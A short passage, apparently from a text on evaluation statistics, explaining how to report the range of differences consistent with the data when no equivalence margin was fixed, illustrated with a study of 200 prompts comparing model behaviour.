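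If nobody set a margin in advance, the evaluator can report how large a difference is still consistent with the data. In the later study of changes in models' behaviour, Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, and acknowledges that the study's reference margins were not fixed before the measurements. For the 200 prompts with an observed delta of zero, the range would be −5.5 to 5.5 points. Readers who would accept a loss of 6 points could treat the models as interchangeable, while those who care about a difference of 2 points would need more data.
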